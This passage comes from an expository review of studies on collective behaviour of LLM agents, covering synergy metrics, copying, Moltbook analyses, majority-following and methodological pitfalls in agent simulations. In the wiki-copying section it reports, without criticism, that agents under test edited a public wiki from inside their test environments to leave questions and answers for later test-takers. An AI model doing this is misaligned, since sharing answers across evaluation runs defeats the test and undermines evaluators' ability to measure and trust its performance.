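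The pooled result therefore rejects the hypothesis that the real games are like their shuffled versions. It does not show that most groups had synergy, or that any group had much. It also depends on the shuffle being a fair comparison in every game. If rearranging the blocks slightly lowers the shuffled scores for some reason other than coordination, Fisher's method combines 600 instances of that small error into an overwhelmingly significant result.

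Riedl also subtracted the median shuffled score from each game's real score and tested whether the differences tended to be positive. They did, but most were small, with a median of 0.073 after trends were removed, and at least a quarter were negative. A positive difference is weaker evidence than a positive Ψ, because Rosas and colleagues' proof applies only to Ψ, and because the real score may still be negative, just less so than the shuffled one. With two categories, Ψ can't exceed 1 bit, yet the largest difference was 4.881, so the shuffled versions of that game must have scored far below zero.

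### Short games and the choice of group signal

Estimates of mutual information from a small sample are usually too high, because random data contain accidental patterns. If one variable has *a* possible values, the other has *b*, and there are *N* observations, the expected error is roughly

$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

Many of the games were short, and about 23% ended before round ten. A pair of agents has four possible combinations of high and low in one round and four in the next, which makes sixteen possibilities across the two rounds. With only ten observations, the current guesses of two agents guessing at random would appear to carry about 0.65 bits of information about their next guesses, and much of that would count as synergy. The same error lowers Ψ, because it inflates ten terms that the formula subtracts and only one that it adds.

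Riedl used only two categories partly for this reason, and also tried two standard corrections. Comparing the results with shuffled data helps too, because the shuffled data are as short as the real data. As another check, Riedl repeated the pairwise test with the minimum rule for redundancy. Riedl calls this rule conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but that makes the test more lenient, since a larger *R* gives a larger synergy in the equation for *S*.

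The pairwise results changed greatly when Riedl used three categories and a different baseline. The table gives the p-values for synergy above zero in each condition.

| Three-category pairwise test | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| After removing steady trends | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Relative to simulated halving agents | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Only the plain and persona groups show synergy against the first baseline, and only the theory-of-mind groups do against the second, which Riedl considers stricter. Riedl reads this as evidence that only the theory-of-mind groups coordinated more than separate agents following the same feedback would. That interpretation is reasonable, but it means the synergy in the other two conditions may come from the halving strategy. The whole-minus-parts test gave steadier results, which remained significant in all three conditions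 when the analysis used three categories and removed trends.

The choice of group signal matters too. The group's error is a sum over agents, much like the average position of the random walkers, so its past value can predict its next value better than its parts do, even when the agents don't interact. The analysis also splits the error at its median, so "high" means high for that game, not above the target. A group whose total alternates between 130 and 140 has a perfectly predictable error but never wins. Riedl got similar results with another group signal, the weighted combination of guesses that varies most. Riedl and Rosas now recommend that researchers report at least one alternative signal and state exactly what their shuffle preserves and destroys.

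### Synergy and success

Linking synergy to success is hard because a game ends when the group wins. Groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop complicated patterns, which can make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds, and gave some games extra weight to make up for those that had already ended.

Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). This may mean that agents need to share a goal and contribute different things. However, synergy was not assigned at random, so something else about these groups could have caused both the synergy and the success.

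A further analysis tested whether the theory-of-mind instructions raised success by raising synergy. The estimated gain was 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 7 points (p = 0.053). The paper describes this result as marginal in the main text but significant in the appendix. Even if the effect is real, it was too small to produce a significant difference in success between the conditions. It is also hard to reconcile with the pairwise test over full games, where the theory-of-mind condition had the fewest groups with significant synergy.

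Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 games per condition for each. The table shows the range across the three conditions and whether the pooled tests were significant.

| Model | Games won | Groups whose agents had distinct habits | Pairwise synergy | Triplets predict group error ($I_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5–14% | 80–92% | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53–61% | 68–86% | Yes | Yes |
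| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60–75% | 64–86% | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3 235B | 51–71% | 89–97% | Yes | No |

The smallest model lost most of its games, yet its groups had distinct habits, pairwise synergy and a predictable group error. Most of these groups kept alternating between too high and too low, which may be why their error was predictable. Qwen3's groups won more than half of their games without a significant $I_3$. Some of its agents reasoned endlessly when the feedback seemed contradictory. For example, an agent told that 8 was too low and 9 too high might reread the rules repeatedly without realising that the other agents had changed their guesses.

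Measuring synergy against a suitable shuffled comparison can therefore show that agents' actions are coupled, but not that the group is good at anything, since a tightly coupled group can still be predictably wrong. These tests would be harder to apply to an open society such as Moltbook, because Rosas and colleagues' theory assumes that researchers can observe every relevant part of the system. On Moltbook, they can't see what each agent reads or what its owner has told it to do.

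Riedl states that the study does not try to show that teams beat solo agents, so it can't replace a performance test with equal resources. A solo agent would have a large advantage in this game because it would control the whole total and could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. The game is hard because control is divided among ten agents that can't talk to each other.

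## What population patterns do and do not show

Researchers can look for patterns in a whole population of agents without giving it a task. They may find that a few threads attract most of the comments, that many agents use the same words, or that nearly all agents settle on one answer. None of these patterns requires any agent to be good at anything, and some can appear even if the agents never interact.

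Suppose 1,000 copies of one model each choose a number from 1 to 10, and 800 choose 7. They look like a group with a convention, although no copy has seen another's answer. Agents that interact can agree by copying the answers they see, which may be right, wrong or arbitrary.

### Patterns that copying can produce

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) tests how much of a population's behaviour copying can explain. It studies agents that OpenAI was testing on timed questions in May and June 2026. The agents found they could edit a small public wiki from inside their test environments, and they used it to leave questions and answers for others taking the same test. Each agent ran for only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. The main analysis covers 1,201 usernames. For each edit, the record shows what the agent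 wrote and which page and recent edits it could have seen.

Each agent chose a page to write on, a username and what words to use. In all three cases, its chance of choosing an option was close to that option's share of what it could see. If 20% of recent usernames contained "Scout", about 20% of new ones did too.

The researchers simulated agents choosing pages to see what this rule produces. Each time a simulated agent switches pages, it creates a new one 26% of the time, the rate on the real wiki. Otherwise it picks a line at random from the last 100 edits and writes on that page. This puts the page back at the top of the list, so other agents are more likely to choose it.

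| Usernames that wrote on a page | Share of pages, real wiki | Share of pages, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 21% | 19% |
| 10 or more | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| 20 or more | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 or more | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The simulated agents have no idea which pages are useful, but they still produce a few crowded pages and many quiet ones.

Copying also produced what look like local cultures. Agents wrote the same thing in different ways, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a test. When the page and the recent edits mostly used different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time. Each page therefore tended to be consistent, but conventions varied between pages.

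The evidence for the username model is weaker than the evidence for the page model. In the username model, agents invent 7% of the parts of their names and copy the rest. The model closely matches the number of distinct parts and the count of the most common one, but the researchers chose the 7% to match those two figures.

The copying models explain where and how agents wrote, but not whether the notes helped. An agent that found the right answer on the wiki may have correctly answered a question it would otherwise have gotten wrong, but the study did not measure this.

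The benefit of copying depends on what agents copy. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents searched a space for the position with the highest payoff. Among programs that followed statistical search rules, copying correlated strongly with payoff (0.87 to 0.90). Language-model agents copied the most, but their copying correlated only weakly with payoff (0.25), and they did worse than the statistical programs.

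### Regular activity on Moltbook without lasting influence

De Marzo and colleagues studied about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook and found many regularities known from human forums. One is a heavy-tailed distribution of comments, in which most posts receive few but a small number receive very many. Posts with at least 100 comments make up 0.49% of all posts but hold roughly 62% of the comments. Within this group, posts with ten times as many comments are about 17 times as rare.

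Some of the largest threads were large because automated accounts had flooded them with repetitive comments. The researchers identified 33,578 posts flooded in this way and excluded them from the analysis. These posts were 0.8% of the total but contained about half of the stored comments.

A Moltbook discussion with ten times as many comments as another receives about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. Downvotes can't explain the difference, because they make up only 0.31% of votes. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for the author's standing and the age of the post. Its cause is unknown, and it doesn't show whether long discussions contain better answers.

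De Marzo and colleagues attribute Moltbook's regularities to agents following majorities and preferring popular content, and cite the wiki study in support. But the wiki study found that visibility mattered much more than popularity. When two pages had similar numbers of previous authors, one that filled ten lines of the recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as one that filled a single line. The number of previous authors made little difference beyond the first few when pages were similarly visible. These effects are harder to separate on Moltbook because its feed can rank posts by votes, which makes popular posts more visible.

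Li and colleagues studied socialization on Moltbook over its first 12 days. They found that the average content of a day's posts soon settled, and from then on the similarity between daily averages was close to 1, its maximum. Individual posts remained very different from one another.

A stable average is what one would expect from a large number of posts, even if agents have no effect on one another. Suppose the average similarity between two posts is *s*, whether they come from the same day or different days. If each day has *N* posts, the similarity between two daily averages is about

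$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)/N}.$$

With *s* = 0.1, the similarity between daily averages is 0.69 for days with 20 posts and 0.999 for days with 10,000. The interaction data for Moltbook include 19 agents on 28 January and 23,262 on 4 February. The daily averages would therefore have become much more alike over that week even if agents had kept writing about the same things.

Li and colleagues' finding that agents did not adapt to votes is more informative because it rests on a comparison. When they shuffled the vote scores among each agent's posts and repeated the calculation, the results looked almost the same. They also ranked agents each day by a measure that gives more weight to comments from agents that attract attention. Fewer than ten agents stood out on any day, and they were different agents on different days.

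Finally, the researchers posted 45 requests for recommendations of influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, but only one received valid references, and those were inconsistent with one another. This suggests the agents had no shared memory of important figures, though the 30 unanswered posts are weak evidence because agents may never have seen them.

The two Moltbook studies are compatible because they measure different things. De Marzo and colleagues mostly count activity, while Li and colleagues follow what particular agents write and which agents attract attention. The share of posts that attract huge discussions can stay small and constant from week to week even if different agents write those posts each time and nobody learns anything from them.

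Agents hardly adapted on Moltbook but copied constantly on the wiki. Both findings could hold because the studies measured different behaviour. The wiki study measured what agents wrote while a page was in front of them, whereas Li and colleagues compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on something with the 20 it wrote afterwards. An agent could imitate a thread while replying to it and then return to its usual subjects.

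### Conventions and majority-following

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) provides better evidence of a group-level property. In its naming game, two agents at a time each choose a name from a list. They gain points if their choices match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own recent rounds and never sees the whole population. After enough rounds, nearly all the agents use the same name.

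Shared preferences among identical models could explain such agreement, so the researchers also tested agents alone, before they had any history. In some cases these agents had no preference between two names, but groups of them settled on one name much more often than the other.

This can happen if agents respond differently to the two names once the game is under way. Suppose first choices are evenly split between A and B, but after a mismatch, agents that chose B switch to A 60% of the time, while agents that chose A switch to B 50% of the time. A will gradually take over, although a test of first choices would show no bias.

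The bias is therefore emergent in the modest sense. It doesn't show greater ability, because neither name is better than the other. Being able to agree is useful, but the experiment doesn't compare how well the group solves a problem with how well one member could.

Agreement can also spread through much larger groups. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026), in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, measured how strongly agents follow a majority and found that groups of more than 1,000 could coordinate this way. A simple equation shows how following a majority can produce agreement. Let *m* be option A's lead over option B, from −1 if everyone chooses B to 1 if everyone chooses A. If each agent sees the current lead and chooses again, its chance of choosing A is

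$$P(A) = \frac{1+\tanh(\beta m)}{2},$$

where β is the strength of majority-following. The average lead in the next round is tanh(β*m*), which is close to β*m* when the lead is small. A small lead therefore grows if β is above 1 and disappears if β is below 1. With β = 1.5, a lead of 0.1 grows until about 93% of agents choose A. The equation works in the same way whether A is right, wrong or meaningless, so the size of the group that agrees is a measure of conformity, not of ability.

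### When discussion improves a vote

If a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether a group moves towards it. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents. Some groups answered competition mathematics questions with two options, and others agreed or disagreed with political statements. The researchers gave each agent a different persona or solved mathematics problem, and told agents which of their contacts they tended to agree or disagree with.

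Every agent first answered without seeing any messages. It then wrote a two-sentence message defending its answer, read the messages from its contacts and answered again. This continued for eight rounds. On the mathematics questions, the final majority answer was right more often than the first majority answer. With all four models in the main experiments, more groups switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

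Voting alone can't explain this improvement, because both the starting point and the result are majority votes of the same agents. Random copying can't explain it either, because it would make the group's answer worse. Suppose each of 32 agents independently has a 60% chance of starting with the right answer. An immediate vote would be right about 87% of the time, if a coin flip settles ties. If the agents instead copied randomly chosen members until they all agreed, they would end up with the right answer only 60% of the time.

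The messages may have helped because right answers came with better reasons. When El and colleagues fitted a model of how agents influenced one another, contacts with the right answer had more influence. For GPT-4o-mini, the estimated strength of friendly contacts' influence was 2.29 when they were right and 1.98 when they were wrong. The fitted model uses only agents' answers, not the text of their messages, so it can't show why some messages were more persuasive.

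Extra computation is another possible explanation. Agents were instructed to give a "gut answer" without working through the problem. In later rounds they still answered quickly, but after reading other agents' reasons. By the end, a group had produced 1,440 answers and 256 messages, compared with 160 answers for its first vote. A vote among independent agents with the same total token budget would be a fairer comparison. A single agent allowed to work through the problem might do better than the whole group.

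The mathematics results are less extensive than they may seem, because they cover 6,400 groups but only 40 questions. El and colleagues also selected questions that agents answered inconsistently. This left room for discussion to change the result, but the gain may not carry over to questions that agents answer more consistently.

On the political statements, three of the four models tended to move to the right during discussion. The agents clearly influenced one another here too, but improvement could not be measured because there were no correct answers. Even the results on the mathematics questions support only the limited claim that group discussion improved on an immediate vote among agents that were not allowed to reason first.

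### Power laws and "intellectual elites"

A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the number of events of size *x* is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ for some constant α. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) reports power laws in more than 1.5 million events from teams of 8 to 512 agents. These events include agents handing out subtasks and revising or disputing one another's claims. The paper also reports that a small "elite" does a disproportionate share of the work, and that this share grows with team size.

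Many distributions look like power laws over a limited range, so a claim to have found one needs several checks. A common rule of thumb is that the pattern should hold over at least a hundredfold range of sizes. Researchers should also compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal distribution, which also has a long tail but a different shape. On Moltbook, for example, the number of comments per post fitted a power law during the launch, but over eight months a lognormal fitted better.

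Venkatesh and Cui did compare alternatives. The best fit was a truncated power law, which follows a power law at first but falls faster at large sizes. The best of several curves may still fit badly, however. They measured fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve. If the curve were correct and the *n* events were independent, this distance would exceed about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ only 5% of the time. The last column of the table gives this limit for each type of event.

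| What the paper measures | Sizes in the fitted range | Largest ÷ smallest | Reported distance | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks handed out | 5–118 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.0045 |
| Revisions in a chain | 4–74 | 19 | 0.047 | 0.0037 |
| Agents disputing a claim | 4–83 | 21 | 0.039 | 0.0057 |
| Claims merged at once | 3–33 | 11 | 0.051 | 0.0069 |
| All activity following a claim | 8–1,320 | 165 | 0.035 | 0.0039 |

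Only the last measure covers a hundredfold range. Every distance is far above its limit. Venkatesh and Cui describe the distances as low, but with so many events, even a small distance is evidence against the curve. The true limits are higher because the events in a run are not fully independent, but every distance would still be too large even if the data were equivalent to only a fortieth as many independent events.

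The paper also reports values of α for 64 combinations of event, task and team structure. For question-answering tasks, α is exactly 0.18 higher than for coding tasks in all 16 comparisons. For planning tasks, it is exactly 0.22 lower than for coding tasks in all 16. Separate estimates from noisy data would not normally differ by the same amount to two decimal places, so the underlying data would need checking before anyone relied on these values. The values also range from 1.82 to 3.07, although the text gives the range as 2 to 3.

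According to the paper, the most active 10% of agents did 17% of the work in teams of eight and 29% in teams of 512. The same table gives a top-1 share of 4% for teams of eight. If this is the share of work done by the single most active agent, it is impossible, because the largest of eight shares must be at least 12.5%.

Even if the concentration is real, "intellectual elite" is a misleading name for it. Every agent in a team ran the same model with the same prompt and tools, so the busiest agents had no more ability than the others. They may have been busier because their early claims attracted replies, or because the team's structure sent more messages through them. In a star-shaped team, for example, the other agents communicate through one central agent.

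Success fell in the most intense discussions, where 68% of runs failed. Venkatesh and Cui then tested a rule that made agents merge their work when disagreements piled up. It raised the success rate by 2% to 12% relative to the same kind of team without the rule. This is better evidence about performance than the power laws are, but it only compares two ways of organising a team and doesn't show that either beats independent agents.

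### One simulated town per condition

A population of many agents can still provide only one observation. In 2026 the company Emergence AI ran simulated towns of AI agents, once per condition. If two such towns turn out differently, the cause could be the different conditions or chance events early in one run that affected everything afterwards.

El and colleagues' experiments show why repeated runs matter. They ran each group four times with the same agents, question and connections, so only the randomness in the models' output varied. The four runs often ended differently, for example with a clear majority in one and an even split in another.

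Suppose half of all towns collapse, whatever the conditions. Two towns run under different conditions will then have different outcomes half the time, and an observer might wrongly credit the surviving town's conditions. Adding agents to each town doesn't solve this, because agents in the same town affect one another and share a history.

Repeating the runs does help. If all four towns under one condition collapse and all four under another survive, the probability of such a complete split by chance, given four collapses among eight towns, is

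$$\frac{2}{\binom{8}{4}} = \frac{2}{70} \approx 2.9\%.$$

With three towns per condition the figure is 10%, and with one it is 100%. A single run can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens or whether the condition caused it.

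## Human operators, prompts and recognised experiments as other explanations

A striking group result can have a cause outside the group. A person may have written the posts, the researchers' instructions may have determined the outcome, or the models may have recognised a famous experiment and reproduced its known result.

### People behind the accounts

In its first days, Moltbook became famous for agents that discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were responsible for most of this.

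Wiz found that Moltbook could not check whether an "agent" was an AI, and that a person could post as an agent with an ordinary web request. Moltbook's exposed database also let anyone edit existing posts, which Wiz's researchers confirmed by changing a live one.

Wiz counted about 17,000 owners for the first 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents per owner, but anyone could register many agents with a simple program. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 different X accounts linked to agent profiles, and all but eight of these accounts had exactly one agent. *MoltGraph* (2026) found one large exception, the X account of Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, which was linked to 2,328 agents. Schlicht had created many of them to maintain and test the site. The next largest owner had four. A person can hold several X accounts, but these figures don't indicate that a few owners ran most of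 the agents that posted.

Even an owner with one agent can shape what it writes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, surveyed 53 owners and found that 50 had changed their agent's setup, about two-thirds of them at least weekly. The survey covered only agents whose posts were more distinctive than most, so other owners may make fewer changes. One owner they interviewed had an agent that wrote about affordable food. When its replies became repetitive, the owner broadened its subject to finance. A researcher who saw only the forum might have attributed the change to other agents' influence.

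*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts and found that the agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. The resemblance could come from explicit instructions or from what an agent picks up while working for its owner.

### Timing as a sign of human prompting

Li tried to separate human prompting from autonomous activity by looking at when agents post. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any time. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap:

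$$\text{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}.$$

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours between posts. The average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.63, so the coefficient of variation is 0.16. Another agent leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours. The average is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 6 and the coefficient is 1.5.

Li applied this measure to posts from Moltbook's first two weeks.

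| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These shares cover only the 9,838 authors with at least five posts. The method classed 2.7% of all 55,932 authors in the data as autonomous and 9.6% as human-influenced, and did not clearly classify the rest.

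*Autoreflection* (2026) agrees with Li that very regular posting can prove automation, because no person is likely to post exactly on the hour, day and night, for a week. But it treats irregular posting as much weaker evidence of a person. An agent may post irregularly because it responds when another agent mentions it, reaches a usage limit, or stops when its owner's laptop is off. Researchers also cause some irregularity. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) scheduled its own Moltbook agents to run every 20 minutes, but had to restart some sessions by hand after they hit limits.

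An agent may also visit the site on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts on a random fraction *p* of its visits, the coefficient is $\sqrt{1-p}$. An agent that posts on one visit in ten therefore has a coefficient of 0.95, close to Li's threshold for human influence, even though no human prompted it.

On 5 February, during the study period, Moltbook's visiting schedule also changed from every few hours to every 30 minutes. An agent that posted every four hours for two days and then every half hour for a day would have a coefficient of 1.17. Li's method would class it as human-influenced even though it had followed the site's instructions exactly.

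Zerhoudi and colleagues timed 100 very active agents and found that 99 were irregular by the same coefficient, although the speed of their activity suggested scripts. That analysis combined posts and comments, whereas Li used only posts, so it doesn't test Li's method directly. But Li's data include 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma", all from authors with very irregular timing. Such posts are at least as likely to come from a script as from a person prompting an agent each time.

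The method can also miss human influence. An owner can write a detailed prompt once and leave the heartbeat running, and the agent will post the owner's views at regular intervals. *Behind the Prompt* argues that for any post an agent might write unprompted, some private instruction could have produced the same post at the same time. An observer who sees only the text, timing, votes and replies therefore can't tell whether a post was prompted. An agent that responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write an instruction was probably acting alone, but a slow response could occur with or without a person's instruction.

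Li compared the timing results with two other possible signs of human involvement, the content of posts (such as promotional language) and the kind of X account that owned the agent. Neither was significantly associated with timing, and both scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Li concludes that the three signs capture different aspects of human influence. The result is equally consistent with timing not measuring human influence at all, and Li had no set of agents known to be prompted or unprompted with which to test the two explanations.

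### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li's main evidence for the method is a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some agents differently from others. A security breach forced Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. The site reset every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that agents with irregular timing returned first because people were involved.

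But every agent needed a person to reconnect it, so an agent's early return shows that its owner was paying attention, not that the owner was writing or requesting its posts.

The shutdown may also have made agents look irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for three days, loses access for 44 hours, and then posts every four hours for another three days. Its coefficient over the whole period is 1.28, which puts it in the human-influenced group. An agent that joined after the restart and posted just as regularly would have a coefficient of zero. Li excluded gaps shorter than one second but describes no correction for the shutdown. If Li made none, the calculation produced some of the irregularity among returning agents, and the natural experiment can't validate the method.

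Li classed 47.9% of active authors as autonomous for 3–6 February and 39.3% for 7–10 February, compared with 15.3% for the full two weeks. Neither short period includes the shutdown, and the second also excludes the change of schedule. This may help explain the higher shares, but the periods also cover different sets of agents, which could contribute to the difference.

Li's account of the restart is inconsistent, too. In one passage, Li attributes the high autonomous share after 3 February to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before people did, which is the opposite of the claim about the first six hours. The shutdown's stated start on 31 January and end on 3 February are about 68 hours apart. A 44-hour shutdown would fit a start on 1 February, the date in Li's introduction. Li completed the study in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

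### Six viral subjects and four busy accounts

Li also looked for the origins of six subjects that had attracted attention outside Moltbook. For each one, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, checked its author's timing, and compared how common the subject was before and after the shutdown. Li classed a subject as probably started by people if its first author had a coefficient above 1, or if its share of posts fell by more than half.

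| Subject | First author's timing | Fall in share after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" stories | Not classed | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classed | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

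Li stresses that no subject began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this would not be surprising even if the first authors were a random sample. Only four of these first authors had a timing class, and 15.3% of all authors with a timing class were autonomous, so the chance that none of the four would be autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%.

The falls in popularity are also hard to interpret. Stories about "my human" became much rarer, yet Li attributes the stories to Moltbook's skill file, which suggested that agents write about helping their owners. A subject can fade because agents or their owners have moved on. The first use of a keyword may have little to do with what later went viral. For example, the keywords for consciousness included "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

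Li cites more direct evidence about some of the famous posts. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. This evidence doesn't depend on the timing method, but it covers only those screenshots.

Li's strongest evidence of hidden coordination comes from four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those in the first part of the data. They posted nearly all of these comments on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Four independent agents would be very unlikely to keep commenting so close together, so one operator with a script is a plausible explanation. However, the comments were unusually varied, and Li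 says this could be because there were several operators or because the prompts were deliberately varied.

The figure of 32.4% is a share of the 405,707 comments in that part of Li's data, not of the millions on the site.

Secret help from owners can't explain why Moltbook did so badly on the *Superminds Test*, because giving an agent the right answer can only raise the group's score. Owners may have contributed to the low participation, though, by giving their agents other things to do. A high score would have been much harder to interpret. Researchers would have needed owners' prompt logs, or agents of their own, to show that the answers had come from the agents.

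### Instructions that produce the result

Researchers who run their own agents can rule out secret operators, but they still write the agents' instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines how often such instructions undermine studies that simulate human social behaviour with groups of language-model agents. It checks 576 studies from 350 papers against six principles.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
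|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do, not to a summary written by researchers | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents towards the expected behaviour | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell which experiment they are in | 37.7% |
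| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about real people | 36.1% |

Of the 576 studies, 91.1% failed at least one principle and only 14 passed all six. The percentages in the table leave out studies that reported too little to judge, so the true rates are probably lower. But failing one principle doesn't make a study's conclusion wrong. For example, a study that lacks data about real people fails on realism even if its agents interacted freely and its instructions were neutral.

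To measure steering, the researchers gave six recent models each study's instructions and stated goal and asked whether the instructions pushed agents towards the expected result. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of the instructions as steering. This figure is a rough estimate because the rate varied widely between models, with GPT-5.6 Terra flagging 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27%. The models also agreed only moderately with human judges on a sample of 33 simulations, partly because the models often treated an assigned personality as steering and the human judges did not.

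The researchers also repeated five published experiments, changing them to meet the principles. One simulated the spread of fake news among 30 agents over 20 rounds. The original instructions said that people often show confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits what they already believe, and told the agents to show it too. An average of 56.1% of agents believed the fake news at the end with this instruction, compared with 32.8% without it, so the instruction accounted for much but not all of the effect.

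In another experiment, a version of the telephone game, 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The original instructions told them to relay it "as accurately as possible". When the researchers removed that phrase, the meaning drifted significantly faster. The agents in the original study were therefore accurate partly because they were told to be, so the study could not show how faithfully agents pass on information without that instruction.

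### Models that recognise the experiment

A model can recognise an experiment even from neutral instructions, because its training data include descriptions of many famous studies. *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six models the instructions from different studies and asked them to identify each experiment and its expected outcome. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases overall and in 84.2% of those involving strategic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other.

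A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge when it takes part, but one of the five repeated experiments provides evidence that models sometimes use it. The experiment concerned social balance, the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that relationships among three people tend towards stable patterns. If two people are friends, they should both like or both dislike the third. Agents in the original experiment were told who were friends or enemies and asked whether each new opinion would be positive or negative. Some cited Heider's theory in their reasoning before choosing.

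In the new version, agents had different personalities, worked out one another's relationships from conversation, and described their opinions in their own words. The share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Interaction alone made almost no difference, but the share fell substantially when the researchers varied the agents' profiles and disguised the experiment. Contrary to the theory, many agents stayed friends with two others who disliked each other.

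The effect persisted in the fifth experiment, which simulated a growing social network where a few agents attract many more friends than the rest. The original study told each new agent how many friends the others had, which made the underlying theory easy to recognise. When the researchers hid those numbers and had new agents talk to existing members before choosing friends, a few agents still became far more popular than the others, and the distribution of friends was statistically indistinguishable from the original one.

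These experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, but the recognition rate of 65.2% comes from models released in 2026. Newer models may recognise more experiments, but the results don't show how much recognition changes their behaviour. Recognition also explains some findings better than others. An agent that recognises the naming game may know that the group is supposed to agree on a name, but not which name the others will choose.

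### Spontaneity and capability

The six principles in *The PIMMUR Principles* are mainly for claims about people. The paper states that they don't apply to studies that test only whether a group of machines shows a certain behaviour. Some are still useful for such studies, depending on the claim.

Another of the five repeated experiments, on herd behaviour, shows why interaction matters for any claim of group capability. In the original, researchers told a single agent how many others had chosen each answer to a question, and measured how often it changed its answer. There were no other agents, so the result could show how a model responds to a reported majority, but not what a group can do. In the repeat, the agent had to infer its peers' opinions from a conversation, and it followed them less often.

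Memory matters for claims that a group learns over time. Varied profiles and realism matter for claims about human society, but a team of identical agents can have a real ability even if no human team would behave the same way.

Minimal control and unawareness matter for claims that a behaviour is spontaneous. If researchers tell agents to cooperate, they can't claim that the agents developed cooperation by themselves. But the agents still have the ability to cooperate, even though they were prompted to use it.

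In the hidden-profile experiments, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were correct about twice as often when the researchers asked them to share all their information. Their score without that request is the better guide to what they do when left alone. The higher score shows that they can do more with a suitable instruction, and needing that instruction is no reason to dismiss the gain.

The defence fails if the instructions contain the answer, for example by telling agents which option to choose. Telling them to share their facts only gives them a way of working. A fair comparison also gives the solo agent any instructions that would help it, as with the forum teams' advice on record-keeping.

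A model can also get the answer by recognising the experiment. NASA's ranking for the Moon survival exercise is public, so a model that remembers it could score well without any discussion. That model could also score well alone, so comparing group scores with solo scores would keep researchers from mistaking its memory for a group ability.
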